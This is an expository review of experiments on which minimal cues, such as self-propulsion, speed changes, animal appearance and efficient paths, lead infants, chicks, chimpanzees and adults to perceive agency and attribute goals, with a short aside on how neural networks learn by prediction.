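# Which minimal cues lead a learner to represent something as an agent, in infants, animals and neural networks

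## What it means to represent something as an agent, and how this is tested

Perceiving agency means coming to treat something as pursuing goals. Adults do this with people and animals, and it takes very little for them to do it with dots and triangles on a screen. Babies in their first year do something similar. Psychologists want to know which observable properties of a movement, called cues, trigger this perception. The same question applies to artificial neural networks, which learn from recordings full of goal-directed movement and might come to represent agents as a result.

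The classic demonstration is a film of about two and a half minutes, described in Heider and Simmel's *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944). They made it by moving cardboard cut-outs across a lit glass plate between exposures. A large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move about near a rectangle, part of which opens and closes like a door. Heider and Simmel asked 34 undergraduates to write down what happened. One student described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms, though she eventually called the large triangle "he". All the others described living things, mostly people but birds in two cases, and 19 told a connected story. In a typical story, a man comes to meet a girl, who arrives with another man. The men fight, and the girl hides in the room. The first man follows her in, she escapes with the second, and the first smashes the walls in a rage.

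A second group of 36 students answered a questionnaire about the film. Thirty-five of them called the large triangle aggressive or something similar, and 33 said the disc went into the house for protection. A third group of 44 saw the film in reverse. All but two still described human actions, but their stories varied widely. One was about Man, Woman, Evil and Fate, another about a prisoner and his executioner, and another about two parents quarrelling over a child. The shapes were the same in both versions, so the agreement among students who saw the film forwards must have come from how the shapes moved.

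### Agents, living things and goals

Descriptions of the film mix several ideas that need to be separated before the experiments on babies make much sense. An agent is something that an observer represents as pursuing goals and adjusting what it does to circumstances. Because the definition depends on the observer, a cardboard triangle can be an agent for the person watching it. Animacy is the property of being alive or looking alive. A goal is the end state that an observer takes a movement to be aimed at.

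Seeing something as alive is different from crediting it with a goal. A houseplant is alive, but its owner can water it for years without thinking it has a goal. A speeded-up film of a bean shoot searching for a pole might change the owner's mind, which suggests how much depends on movement. Nobody thinks a thermostat is alive, yet "it is trying to keep the room at 20 degrees" is a good way to predict what it will do when someone opens a window. A wind-up toy looks alive as it waddles across a table, but it keeps waddling when it reaches a wall, so its behavior is easier to predict by thinking about its spring than by crediting it with a goal.

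The literature does not use "animacy" and "agency" consistently. *When shapes are more than shapes* (Torabian and Grossman, 2023), a review of the research that followed Heider and Simmel, defines animacy as the judgement that psychological reasoning is appropriate for a thing. This definition already includes some agency. It is safer to keep the two apart, because an infant who stares at a lively dot has shown some sensitivity to animacy but has not yet shown that it attributes goals to the dot.

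Goal attribution, then, needs its own test. Robson and Kuhlmeier (2016), in *Infants' Understanding of Object-Directed Action*, define it as forming an expectation or prediction about the target and nature of someone's action. The prediction has to cover situations the observer hasn't already seen. A baby who has watched a hand go left ten times can expect it to go left again without attributing a goal to the action. To test for goal attribution, an experimenter has to change the circumstances so that the old goal and the old movement lead to different predictions.

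### Tests that do not rely on words

What people write about a film is weak evidence of how they represent it. They may use words like "chase" and "fight" only because they are convenient. Heider and Simmel used such words in their own summary of the scenes because a purely geometrical description would be too hard to follow, although they knew the figures were cardboard. Instructions also influence the answers. Heider and Simmel told their second group to interpret the movements as the actions of persons, and the first question was "What kind of a person is the big triangle?" It is therefore no evidence that everyone in this group described the shapes as persons. Their agreement about which one was the bully is better evidence, because the instructions didn't tell them that. Babies and chicks can't give written descriptions at all, so studying them requires other measures.

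The simplest behavioural measure is a preference, meaning which of two things the subject approaches, reaches for or looks at more. Torabian and Grossman report that babies a couple of days old already look more at shapes that start moving by themselves or change speed, and that by about six months babies prefer a shape that has helped another shape over one that has hindered it. A preference shows that the subject can tell the two things apart but not why it prefers one, although a careful design can narrow this down. In one experiment in their review, ten-month-olds watched a lion puppet choose between two objects, and then elephant puppets lifted doors to let it reach one or the other. The babies favoured the elephant that opened the way to the lion's preferred object, but only if the elephants had been present when the lion chose, which is hard to explain by the elephants' appearance.

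Another measure is gaze following, meaning whether a baby looks where something else has turned to look. Babies will do this for an unfamiliar object if it has a face or has been responding to their babbling and movements. This suggests that they represent the object as an agent, since there is little point in following the gaze of something that cannot see. Both findings come from the literature survey in *The pupil collaboration* (Sirois, Brisson and colleagues, 2023). The survey also mentions that experimenters can partly train eight- and nine-month-olds to follow gaze by conditioning them, so gaze following alone doesn't show that a baby represents the object as an agent.

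Most of the evidence comes from looking time, on the principle that babies look longer at what they did not expect. A typical procedure, from Woo, Liu and Spelke (2023), in *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches*, goes like this:

1. The baby sits facing a screen, with a parent behind who has instructions not to speak. On the screen an actor reaches for one of two toys and touches it.
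2. An experimenter who can see only the baby's face, and does not know which event is playing, times how long the baby looks. The trial ends when the baby has looked away for two seconds in a row, or after 45 seconds.
3. The same event repeats. The baby gets bored and looks less each time, a decline that psychologists call habituation. The repeats stop once three consecutive trials have drawn no more than half as much looking as the first three did, or after 12 trials in any case.
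4. The toys swap places. The baby sees the new arrangement once with no reaching, so that the swap itself is no longer news.
5. The actor now reaches for one toy and then the other on alternate trials, and the experimenter compares how long the baby looks at each kind of reach.

Other laboratories vary the details. The experiments in *Agency Attribution in Infancy* have a maximum of 14 trials. Many studies drop the boredom rule and show every baby the same fixed number of trials, a method called familiarisation.

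### Woodward's experiment

The best-known experiment of this kind is Amanda Woodward's 1998 study. Babies repeatedly watched a hand reach for and grasp one of two toys. The hand always took the same path to the same toy in the same place, so this phase couldn't show which of these a baby had taken in. Woodward then swapped the toys' positions. In one test event the hand took a new path to the same toy, and in the other it took the old path to the other toy. A baby who has treated the first toy as the goal of the reach should find the second event odd, even though the arm moves exactly as before. Much of the later research on cues repeats this target-switch test with something other than a hand.

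Nine-month-olds looked longer when the hand grasped the new toy. Woodward showed other nine-month-olds the same events with a rod about the size of the actor's arm touching the toy, and they did not show this pattern. Five-month-olds who saw the hand also looked longer when it grasped the new toy, but the effect was weaker. Six-month-olds showed the effect for a hand but not for an inanimate object with moving digits that closed on the toy. A further control showed that babies were not reacting to the way the hand hid part of the toy.

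The rod serves as a control. If babies simply found a change of toy more eye-catching than a change of path, they should have done so with the rod too. But the comparison can't identify the cue, because a hand differs from a rod in nearly every way that might matter. A hand is familiar, covered in skin, and part of a person who moves on her own. Researchers have since adapted the procedure to other species. *Do Domestic Dogs Understand Human Actions as Goal-Directed?* describes a version in which dogs watch either a stranger or a black box interact with one of two objects, a globe and a watering can.

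### What longer looking can and cannot show

Equal looking is harder to interpret than longer looking, because it doesn't prove that infants see no goal in a reach. Woo and colleagues gave the target-switch test to twenty three-month-olds, who cannot yet reach for things themselves, and they looked for 22.00 seconds at one kind of reach and 22.02 at the other. Earlier researchers had taken results like this to mean that babies so young see no goal. Woo and colleagues proposed instead that the babies saw a goal but didn't know whether it was the toy or the place, since everything they had watched fitted both. Other three-month-olds who saw the actor reach for the same toy wherever it stood came to expect her to go for that toy, and those who saw her reach to the same place whatever stood there came to expect the place.

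Positive results can also be hard to interpret. Sirois and colleagues point out that in Woodward's test the new toy always stands in the old toy's place, so a baby who merely liked watching the hand follow its familiar path would also look longer at the event meant to reveal a change of goal. They showed 30 nine-month-olds all four combinations of old or new toy with old or new path, and found no reliable difference in looking at the scene as a whole. When they examined where on the screen the babies looked, they found an effect of the hand's path but not of the toy's identity. Seven teams then analysed pupil sizes from the same recordings. Two found no effect, and the other five did not agree on a pattern.

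This is a problem for Woodward's account, but it deserves only moderate weight. Each baby saw each test event once, compared with three times in Woodward's study, the hand started from a different position, and another 32 babies began the experiment but contributed no data. More importantly, a preference for familiar paths does not explain why babies reacted to the hand but not to the rod. Studies of anticipation, which track whether a baby looks at the toy before the hand reaches it, also have mixed results. Robson and Kuhlmeier cite one in which babies looked ahead to the old toy, while Sirois and colleagues cite a later direct replication attempt that failed.

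A broader complaint is that looking times are too noisy to trust, or that they measure only how new a picture is to the baby's eye. Paulus (2022) went so far as to argue that psychologists should give the method up, while Stahl and Kibbe (2022) defended it as an important tool. The best evidence on the matter is a meta-analysis, a pooled reanalysis of earlier experiments. Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*, gathered 76 studies of 1,899 babies between three and twelve months old. Some of the studies were about physical surprises, such as a ball that hovers in mid-air, and others about psychological ones, such as an agent that jumps over an obstacle that is no longer there. In every study the expected test event also looked new, which allowed them to separate two quantities:

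- violation effect = looking at the unexpected event − looking at the expected event
- novelty effect = looking at the expected event − looking at the last event before the test

The violation effect was 2.1 seconds and the novelty effect was 1.7 seconds. Relative to how much looking times vary, these effects are 0.29 and 0.24, which are too close to call different. If babies were responding to novelty in both cases, the same factors should affect the size of both effects, but they did not. Babies who got bored faster before the test reacted more strongly to new sights but no more strongly to unexpected events. The violation effect was instead smaller in studies of older babies, though researchers may well give older babies subtler displays.

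The violation effect may be smaller than the published results suggest. One test for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print successes, suggested that weak results were missing, and two methods of correcting for this reduced the effect to 0.17 or 0.23. Both values are above zero, but an effect that small is easy to miss with 25 babies, the average sample size in the set. Kunin and colleagues also had to exclude several papers in which babies looked longer at the familiar or expected event, because those papers lacked the necessary statistics.

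Even taken at face value, the meta-analysis shows only that broken expectations hold a baby's attention, not what those expectations are about. The violation effect was about as large for balls as for agents, so a long look does not by itself show that the baby attributed a goal. Sirois and colleagues mention a computer model that learns the statistics of events and ends up looking ahead to the "goal" of a movement, though nobody built any understanding of goals into it. A baby who had only learned to associate a particular hand with a particular bear would also pass the target-switch test. Ruling that out requires displays that keep the pairing the same and change something else, such as whether a wall is in the way.

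### Necessary, sufficient and contributing cues

Claims about cues come in different strengths. A cue is necessary if learners never attribute a goal without it. It is sufficient if it produces goal attribution on its own, with the other cues stripped out. It contributes if it makes goal attribution more likely while everything else stays the same:

P(goal attribution | cue present, rest equal) > P(goal attribution | cue absent, rest equal)

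A cue can contribute without being necessary or sufficient, and the human hand is probably an example. Woodward's experiment with a rod suggests that a hand helps. A hand cannot be necessary, because babies also attribute goals to things without hands, as Robson and Kuhlmeier note in their review. It also does not seem to be sufficient, because three-month-olds gave no sign of inferring a goal when Woo and colleagues showed them an actor who moved passively.

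One solid experiment in which babies attribute a goal without a cue shows that the cue is not necessary. Showing that a cue is necessary is harder, because goal attribution has to disappear every time the cue is removed. The claim therefore rests on null results, the kind of evidence that misled people about three-month-olds. Claims that a cue is sufficient also need a qualification. Even when the display is a single moving box, the babies watching it have already spent months watching people, so the experiment can only show that the cue is sufficient for a learner with that history.

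### How a neural network learns by prediction

An experimenter can choose the data a neural network learns from. A network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, often billions. In the relevant kind of training, a computer program gives the network part of some data and has it predict the rest, such as the next word of a text, the next frame of a video or the next move in a game. The program measures the error, shifts each number slightly in the direction that would have reduced it, and repeats this an enormous number of times. No one specifies what the network should represent, and training tends to favour whatever internal states improve the predictions. The experimenter can filter the data by removing chosen material before training starts, for example every text that mentions people, but the network can still learn from any cues to agency in the remaining data.

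## Self-propulsion and changes of speed

Self-propulsion is an obvious candidate for a minimal cue to agency. It means that something starts or changes its motion with no visible outside cause, as when a beetle sets off from rest on a still day. In *The infant's theory of self-propelled objects* (1990), the psychologist David Premack proposed that babies divide objects into those that can start and stop moving without help and those that can't.

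On this theory, babies respond to changes in motion, whether from rest to motion, from one speed to another or from one direction to another. Motion itself does not matter, since a ball keeps rolling after someone has pushed it. The baby perceives a cause when another object touches a thing just before its motion changes, and an intention when a self-propelled object changes its motion unaided. Premack called both perceptions hard-wired, meaning that they need the right stimulation but no repeated experience.

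Premack's proposal had more conditions than later summaries suggest. He added in a footnote that the changes must come often enough to pass some threshold, and that an object rising and falling in identical cycles might not look intentional. For an infant to see a particular goal, there had to be more than one self-propelled object. In Premack's example, two balls bounce together until one gets stuck in a hole and the other knocks it free, and the baby then sees one ball as aiming to affect the other. Seven years later, Premack and Premack (1997) proposed that infants interpret an object as intentional only if it both moves spontaneously and acts in a goal-directed way.

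A baby can react to a self-propelled object without perceiving any intention. The baby might only expect the object to obey different physical rules, or might find it attractive because it looks alive. The baby might instead attribute a goal to the object, and a claim about agency requires evidence of this. Researchers need different experiments to test for these three reactions, and the results differ.

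### What babies expect a self-moving box to do

Luo, Kaufman and Baillargeon (2009) ran the main experiments on physical expectations, and Baillargeon, Wu and colleagues (2009) describe the first in detail in a chapter of *The Origins of Object Knowledge*. Five-month-olds watched a low box with a hidden motor travel to the right, go behind a screen and come back a few seconds later. One group saw a gloved hand hit the box to start it moving. The other group saw the hand stay still while the box started moving by itself. The experimenters then removed the screen and showed two events. In one, the box reached a wall and came back. In the other, the wall was further away, and the box turned back without touching anything.

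Babies who had seen the hand start the box looked reliably longer when the box turned round in the open, while those who had seen it start by itself looked about equally long at both events. The box, its path and the motor noise were the same for both groups, so the difference in looking must come from how the box started.

*Domain-specific perceptual causality in children depends on the spatio-temporal configuration* (Schlottmann, Cole and colleagues, 2013) summarises later experiments that extended this to other events. Babies showed no surprise when a self-moving box stayed put after something hit it, or hung in mid-air after a hand let go of it. The same events surprised them when the box had only ever moved with the help of a hand. Babies were still surprised when a self-moving box vanished from behind a screen or passed through an obstacle.

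Luo and colleagues concluded that babies think a self-moving object has an internal source of energy, which it can use to turn round or resist a push. These expectations don't involve a goal, and someone who knows that a toy car has a battery would have much the same ones. The psychologist Alan Leslie calls such an object a "mechanical agent", as opposed to an intentional one.

Baillargeon and colleagues also argue that babies assume a new object is inert until they see clear evidence otherwise. In an earlier experiment, seven-month-olds watched a human-sized pillar on wheels roll behind a screen, after which a second pillar rolled out the other side. With the screen gone, the babies looked longer if the first pillar stopped short and the second moved off by itself than if the two collided. When a man and a woman walked the same paths, the babies tended to look equally at both events. They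 apparently assumed that something had to push a pillar, although they had not seen what set either one rolling.

Babies also remember which objects move by themselves. Markson and Spelke, in *Infants' Rapid Learning About Self-Propelled Objects*, showed seven-month-olds one wind-up toy animal that moved on its own and another that a hand moved. When both toys later stood still, the babies looked longer at the one that had moved on its own, even after a 15-minute delay. They learned less reliably when the toys were unfamiliar or had no face, body parts or lifelike movement, which suggests that babies this young use appearance and motion together.

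### Attraction to lifelike movement

Newly hatched chicks allow a cleaner test than five-month-old infants, who have already spent months watching people. Experimenters can hatch chicks in the dark and control the first moving thing they see. Chicks can walk almost at once, and in their first days they imprint, forming a strong attachment to something they have seen, usually their mother in nature, and following it. Their early preferences therefore indicate what an animal without visual experience treats as worth following.

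Mascalzoni and colleagues gave chicks a choice between a self-propelled object and one set in motion by physical contact. The chicks preferred the self-propelled one. Lemaire and Vallortigara (2022) review this and other experiments in *Life is in motion (through a chick's eye)*.

Rosa-Salva and colleagues tested changes of speed without showing the chicks how the motion started. Di Giorgio, Lunghi and colleagues (2021) describe the design in *Newborns' sensitivity to speed changes as a building block for animacy perception*. A red ball appeared already moving, crossed a screen in a straight line and disappeared at the far side. On one screen it suddenly sped up a third of the way across and returned to its original speed after two thirds, while on the other it kept a constant speed. Chicks preferred the ball that changed speed, but not when something hid the moments of change, so the visible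 change attracted them rather than a side effect such as the ball's shorter crossing time. Two later studies replicated the preference.

Only living things reliably move upward by themselves, or nearly so, since smoke and bubbles do it too. Bliss, Vasas and colleagues (2023), in *A spontaneous gravity prior*, put each chick between two monitors for 20 minutes and tracked where it spent its time. They scored preference from 0 to 100%, with 50% meaning no preference:

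- With 55 chicks, a red circle accelerated upward on one screen and downward on the other, at the rate of a falling object. The median preference for the rising circle was 60.5% (p = 0.014).
- With 51 chicks, both circles moved at a constant speed. The preference for the rising one was 63.2% (p = 0.044).
- With 48 chicks, both circles rose, one accelerating and one at a constant speed. The chicks had no preference.
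- With 31 chicks, a falling circle competed with a blank screen. The chicks went strongly for the falling circle, so fear of it cannot explain the earlier results.

Chicks mildly prefer rising circles to falling ones, but will accept a falling one if there is nothing else to look at.

Di Giorgio and colleagues measured where human newborns looked when shown two objects side by side, one of which kept a constant speed. They tested 48 babies between 12 and 139 hours old, in four groups of 11 to 13. The babies had no preference when the other object only sped up or only slowed down. When it sped up and then slowed down again, as in the chick experiment, 11 out of 13 babies preferred it, and their average fixation on it lasted 3.47 seconds, against 2.43 seconds for the steady object (p = 0.035). The babies had no preference when it slowed down first and then sped up.

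This evidence is weak because only one of four small groups produced a positive result, and that result would not remain significant after a standard correction for running four tests. The pattern also fits poorly with the idea that newborns detect an inner source of energy. An object needs such a source to speed up but not to slow down, yet the object sped up in two of the three conditions that did not attract the newborns. An earlier study from the same laboratory fits Premack's idea better, since newborns preferred an object they saw start from rest to one already moving when it appeared.

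In an experiment published in 2000, Tremoulet and Feldman asked adults to watch one small shape change speed and direction, and to rate how alive it looked. Lemaire and Vallortigara report that the ratings were highest when the changes were large and the shape kept its long axis pointing along its path, as most animals do. Parovel (2023) notes in *Perceiving animacy from kinematics* that participants often described the shape as moving toward a target beyond the edge of the display, although no other object was visible. Adults evidently move easily from seeing something as alive to seeing it as pursuing a goal, though describing a goal is not the same as predicting what the shape would do in new circumstances.

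Parovel also reviews displays in which a disc moves down and then up again. If the disc visibly gains energy, it seems to jump rather than bounce, and the effect is strongest over several cycles. This need not contradict Premack's footnote about repetitive bouncing, because a breach of ordinary physics may be enough to make an object look alive, while looking intentional may also require variation.

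Zebrafish swim in short bursts with pauses between them, and work by Larsch and Baier indicates that they are also attracted to a plain dot that moves in a similar way. This stop-and-go rhythm is a very simple cue, and it stands for a fellow fish even though the dot is not shaped like one.

The studies of chicks show that an animal can respond to self-propulsion, speed changes and upward movement before it has learned anything by sight. But when a chick runs towards a rising circle, it shows only that it prefers to be near the circle. The experiment doesn't test whether the chick expects the circle to go anywhere in particular, and a chick could use this preference to find its mother without representing a goal.

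### Goals without self-propulsion

Biro, Csibra and Gergely (2007), in *The role of behavioural cues in understanding goal-directed actions in infancy*, set out to test how self-propulsion and goal attribution are connected. They distinguished three possibilities:

- **Mandatory link:** babies attribute goals only to objects that visibly propel themselves.
- **Exclusive link:** babies refuse to attribute goals to objects that something else has visibly set in motion.
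- **Probabilistic link:** babies are merely more likely to attribute goals to self-propelled objects.

An experiment their group published in 1999 bears on the mandatory link. Babies of nine and twelve months watched a circle fly in from outside the screen, so they never saw what had set it moving. It passed just above a column and landed beside a larger circle. The column's height varied, and the circle flew higher or lower to match. Once the column was gone, both age groups looked longer when the circle flew in the old arc than when it went straight to the same place. This would make sense if they took the landing place to be a goal and expected the circle to reach it efficiently. Babies who had seen the column hanging in the air, where it didn't block the direct route, showed no such expectation.

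The babies in the pillar experiment seem to have taken objects to be inert when they couldn't see what started the motion. This is evidence against defending the mandatory link by proposing that babies assume such objects are self-propelled.

Biro and colleagues then made the outside cause visible by showing 42 twelve-month-olds a yellow circle that rolled in and hit a small red one, which immediately flew over the column and landed beside the target. Adults see this as one object launching another. If babies don't attribute goals to objects that something else has set in motion, they should have looked equally long at the arc and the straight line once the column was gone. They looked longer at the arc (F(1,40) = 4.61, p < 0.05). The experiment had no control group of its own, so it relies on the one from 1999 to rule out a simple preference for arcs.

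Huang, He and Chiang (2025), in *Twelve-month-old infants rationally attribute goals to inanimate objects*, reached the same conclusion with a target-switch test. Their 48 babies watched a circle jump over an obstacle to reach a toy. For some the circle launched itself, and for others a rod launched it, but the movement was otherwise identical. The toy then moved to a new location and a new toy took its old place. In both groups, the babies' interest revived when the circle went to the new toy. A preference for familiar paths could explain this result, as in Woodward's experiment, and also that of Biro and colleagues, whose babies looked longer at the arc they already knew. The best evidence against this explanation is again the control group from 1999, which watched the same kind of flight and showed no such preference.

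Another explanation is harder to exclude. A baby might treat the yellow circle or the rod as the agent, and the red circle as something that it aims well. Someone who watches a footballer chip a ball over a wall of defenders similarly attributes the purpose to the footballer, not the ball. This inference would not be strange, since Biro and colleagues cite a study in which ten- and twelve-month-olds inferred a hidden cause for an object's movement if the object had never appeared to move by itself. If babies did interpret the scene this way, the looking times would be the same, and self-propulsion would still be necessary somewhere in the scene.

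This possibility deserves more weight because infants who treat a plain moving object as an agent stop doing so if it has a rod attached that extends out of view, according to the literature summary in *Chimpanzees attribute agency to virtual animals, but not to self-propelled shapes* (Rapport Munro, Allritz and colleagues, 2026). A rod that stays attached could be steering the object the whole way, whereas one that only launches it would not explain the rest of its path. The safest conclusion is that twelve-month-olds attribute goals to movements without having to see the object start moving by itself. It is less certain whether they always assign the goal to that object. Nobody has run the launching experiments on babies of five or six months.

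Self-propulsion might still make goal attribution more likely when other evidence is lacking. Biro and colleagues tested this on 83 twelve-month-olds. The red circle now rolled straight to the blue target with nothing in the way, which could be an action or merely the result of a push. For half the babies it moved as soon as the yellow circle touched it. For the others it waited half a second, which makes it look as if it set off by itself. The babies then saw three events:

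1. A column blocks the path and the circle jumps over it to the target.
2. A column blocks the path and the circle bumps into it.
3. There is no column, but the circle hops through the air anyway.

Babies who had seen the immediate launch looked about equally at all three events. They didn't even expect the struck circle to bump into the column, although adults tend to assume that physical explanations come first. Babies who had seen the delayed start looked longer at the pointless hop than at the jumping or bumping, which they accepted equally. Biro and colleagues later suggested that these babies saw two possible goals, reaching the blue circle or getting away from the yellow one, so bumping into the column could still fit the second goal.

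They supported this with a strong correlation (r = 0.825) between two scores for each baby: looking time for the hop minus looking time for the jump, and looking time for the hop minus looking time for the bump. But looking time for the hop is part of both scores, so they would correlate at about 0.5 even if a baby's three looking times were unrelated and equally variable. The effect also appeared in only two of the six orders in which babies saw the events. The experiment is good evidence that twelve-month-olds treat self-propelled and launched objects differently, but weaker evidence that the difference lies in attributing a goal.

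### Self-propulsion without goals

Self-propulsion was not sufficient in several studies that Rapport Munro and colleagues summarise. Neither children nor adults treated a shape as an agent when it wandered about at random under its own power. They needed some further sign that the shape controlled what it did, such as choosing between targets, going round an obstacle or responding to someone.

The individual experiments fit this summary. Kamewari and colleagues found that babies of six and a half months attributed a goal to a person and to a humanoid robot that went round an obstacle, but not to a self-moving box that did the same. In a later version, however, six-month-olds attributed a goal to a box that varied its route. *Mind the Gap* describes a study in which toddlers were given a self-moving block to play with. They banged it about as they would any other block and never talked to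 it.

Schlottmann and colleagues tested whether children aged three to seven and adults infer a social event from self-started motion. Participants watched one square approach another, which then moved away, and chose the picture that matched, either a man who had kicked a football or a man chasing another man. If self-started motion were enough, they should have chosen the chase whenever the second square set off without contact. But they chose it reliably only when both squares briefly moved at the same time. If the first square stopped at a distance before the second one left, the choices were ambiguous at best. Hiding the start of the second square's motion made little difference.

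Many of these null results come from control conditions, as Schlottmann and colleagues acknowledge, and equal looking times are weak evidence that babies see no goal. But the null results span different methods and ages, and they usually disappear when the experimenters add another cue, which shows that the methods could have detected goal attribution. The apparent exceptions include other cues. For example, a self-moving box with two targets in front of it also pauses, reverses and chooses between them. Premack's claim that babies automatically see self-propelled motion as intentional is probably wrong in its simple form, and it fits the evidence better with the requirement that Premack and Premack added in 1997.

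### Animal shapes and moving shapes in chimpanzees

Experiments with circles and boxes leave out one obvious cue, whether the thing looks like an animal. Rapport Munro and colleagues compared appearance directly with self-propulsion in a chimpanzee study published in September 2026. In earlier work, they had noticed that chimpanzees who lost food to virtual elephants and gorillas on a touchscreen sometimes spat at them, vocalised or banged on their image. The same chimpanzees had lost many virtual games before and had rarely, if ever, reacted this way. The researchers suspected that the chimpanzees were protesting at a rival, so they used these outbursts as a measure in the new study.

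Six chimpanzees at Leipzig Zoo took part. Each moved through a virtual arena by touching the screen, and got real fruit for walking into a virtual pig or boar. They faced four competitors:

| | Moves by itself | Stays still |
|---|---|---|
| **Animal shape** | a monkey that walks to the prey | a monkey that stands beside the prey |
| **Geometric shape** | a cube or pyramid that glides to the prey | a cube or pyramid that stands beside the prey |

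The monkeys were a capuchin and a rhesus macaque. Which monkey moved, and which of the two geometric shapes moved, varied across chimpanzees. In half of the trials, the chimpanzee could not win. A moving competitor started closer to the prey and always reached it first, after about five seconds. When the competitor was still, the prey fell over beside it, also after about five seconds. Each chimpanzee had 240 of these losing trials over 20 sessions. In the other half, the competitor left the prey alone, which kept the chimpanzees from giving up. The researchers recorded whether the chimpanzee directed an emotional response at the competitor in each losing trial. About 84% of the trials with a response included banging on the competitor's image.

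The chimpanzees responded more often to animals than to geometric shapes (χ² = 8.38, p = 0.004). The difference between moving and still competitors was not significant at the 0.05 level (χ² = 3.48, p = 0.06). Individually, five of the six chimpanzees showed a significant effect of shape and two showed one of movement.

Frustration alone doesn't explain the effect of shape, since a chimpanzee misses out on as much fruit when it loses to a cube as when it loses to a monkey. In trials where the competitor left the prey alone, the chimpanzees still had 24 outbursts at monkeys and only two at geometric shapes. Some went over to bang on a monkey before collecting their prey.

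The result for movement is much less clear than the paper's title implies. A p-value of 0.06 from six animals is not evidence that movement has no effect, and the researchers call it a trend that needs further study. Their statistical model also did not let the effect of movement differ between the two kinds of competitor, so it did not directly test whether moving shapes drew more responses than still ones. However, trials lasted 30 seconds with moving competitors and 20 seconds with still ones, which gave the chimpanzees more time to react to the moving ones and may have inflated the trend.

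Shape was also confounded with movement, because the monkeys walked on their limbs while the cube and pyramid slid along rigidly. Babies are more likely to treat something as an agent if it moves in the rhythmic, non-rigid way that animals do, so movement style could explain part of the apparent effect of shape. The trials with still monkeys should have ruled this out, but the monkeys' heads bobbed slightly throughout. Rapport Munro and colleagues suggest making the shapes hop or the monkeys glide.

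Another difficulty is that all six chimpanzees had already competed against the moving elephant and gorilla. The researchers argue against learned frustration because the outbursts began within the first few sessions, but the chimpanzees could have learned from the earlier experiment that animal shapes on this screen take their food. Banging on a motionless monkey also differs from predicting what it will do, and might show only that a chimpanzee treats animal-shaped things as alive and annoying.

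An earlier study by Kano and Call comes closer to testing for goals. Chimpanzees watched a human hand or a mechanical claw take one of two objects, which then swapped places. Their eye movements showed that they expected the hand, but not the claw, to reach for the same object as before. The hand and the claw moved identically, so appearance made the difference, although these chimpanzees had seen many hands and few, if any, claws.

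In human babies, too, faces, fur and limbs strengthen the effect of movement. *Infants' Attributions of Insides and Animacy in Causal Interactions* (Kominsky, 2022) summarises earlier work in which babies showed more interest when an object turned out to be hollow, but only if it had at least two properties of living things, such as fur and self-generated motion. Appearance also affects which goals infants notice. Biro and colleagues cite a study in which 18-month-olds completed an act after watching a person try and fail to do it, but not after watching a machine fail. In another study, 15-month-olds completed the unfinished act of a non-human object that had a face, moved by itself and responded to others.

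Unlike movement, appearance can be judged at a glance, before a thing has done anything, but it can mislead. Biro and colleagues imagine a walker who passes what looks like a bit of dead branch hanging from a tree. It drops, scurries behind the trunk and vanishes into a hole, and the walker at once decides that it was an animal. Behaviour therefore overrides appearance when the two conflict. Babies can also attribute goals to plain circles, so faces, fur and limbs are not necessary.

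Bliss and colleagues note that newborn babies, chicks and tortoises prefer to look at or approach face-like patterns. Infants can also learn to use a new feature as a cue to goals. Biro and colleagues describe two studies in which infants first saw an unfamiliar feature together with goal-directed behaviour, and later attributed a goal when only the feature was present.

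## Taking the efficient route to an end

Twelve-month-olds attributed a goal to a circle that flew over a column whether it launched itself, something else launched it or its start was out of sight. In each case the circle had to fly, because the column stood between it and the place where it landed. This points to another possible cue, efficiency, which means reaching an end at the lowest cost the surroundings allow. For a given start, end and set of obstacles:

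excess cost of a path = cost of that path − cost of the cheapest path from start to end that avoids the obstacles

A path is efficient if it is the shortest one available or close to it. Suppose a ball is 8 cm from a target, with a thin wall 3 cm high halfway between them. The shortest way over the wall is 5 cm up to the top and 5 cm down again, so a ball that takes this 10 cm route is moving efficiently. If someone removes the wall and the ball takes the same route, the route is no longer efficient, because it is 2 cm longer than necessary.

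Csibra and Gergely argue in *Teleological understanding of actions* that a baby can't expect things to take the shortest path without representing an end, because a path can only be the shortest path *to* somewhere. For example, a hiker who climbs over a hill has chosen a poor route to the village behind it if a flat road runs round the side, but a good route to the viewpoint at the top. The argument is correct, but a baby could instead use a cruder rule, that things move in a straight line unless something blocks them. That rule doesn't involve an end, so experiments have to rule it out.

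Babies also judge efficiency by more than the length of a path. Csibra and Gergely cite experiments in which babies treated an action with fewer steps as more efficient, and accepted a longer detour if the short route meant squeezing through a narrow gap. Csibra and Gergely suggest that babies rely on geometry and on counting steps until they learn more about how much effort different movements take. Babies may therefore mistakenly expect a person to do something anatomically impossible if it looks like the most efficient option.

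### The ball and the wall

Gergely and colleagues published the original experiment in 1995. They showed twelve-month-olds an animation, which Wik (2021), in *Teleological Stance*, a thesis on this line of research, describes step by step:

1. A large ball and a small ball are on opposite sides of a rectangle. The large ball swells and shrinks back, and then the small ball does the same.
2. The small ball moves towards the large one, stops at the rectangle and returns to where it started.
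3. It sets off again, jumps over the rectangle and continues until it touches the large ball.
4. Both balls swell and shrink once more.

Adults describe the balls as if they had thoughts and wishes, much as Heider and Simmel's students described their shapes. The babies watched the animation until they got bored. The experimenters then removed the rectangle and showed two events that both ended with the small ball touching the large one. In one, the small ball went there in a straight line. In the other, it jumped as before, although there was now nothing to jump over.

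A control group saw the same jump with the rectangle behind the small ball, where it blocked nothing, and then the same two test events. During the test, the first group looked longer at the jump, while the control group looked about equally at both events.

If the infants had only been bored with the old movement, they should have found the straight line more interesting, because it was new. A preference for jumps or for familiar movements should have affected the control group too. Gergely and colleagues concluded that the first group saw reaching the large ball as the small ball's goal, and expected the small ball to go straight there once the way was clear.

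The control group doesn't rule out every simpler explanation. A reviewer of a later study suggested that babies might just notice that an object has vanished from a familiar path. When the ball repeats its jump, the missing rectangle is the only change, whereas the straight line looks like a new event. The control group would be less likely to notice the rectangle's absence, because it was never in the ball's path.

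A 2017 experiment by Liu and Spelke, which Wik summarises, avoids this problem. Six-month-olds watched an agent make high jumps with nothing in its way. For one group, the experimenters then placed a low barrier in the agent's path, and it either kept jumping high or made a lower jump that still cleared the barrier. These babies looked longer at the high jump. The barrier was present in both events, so its disappearance can't explain the difference. The rule that things go straight unless something blocks them can't explain it either, because it doesn't specify how high a jump should be.

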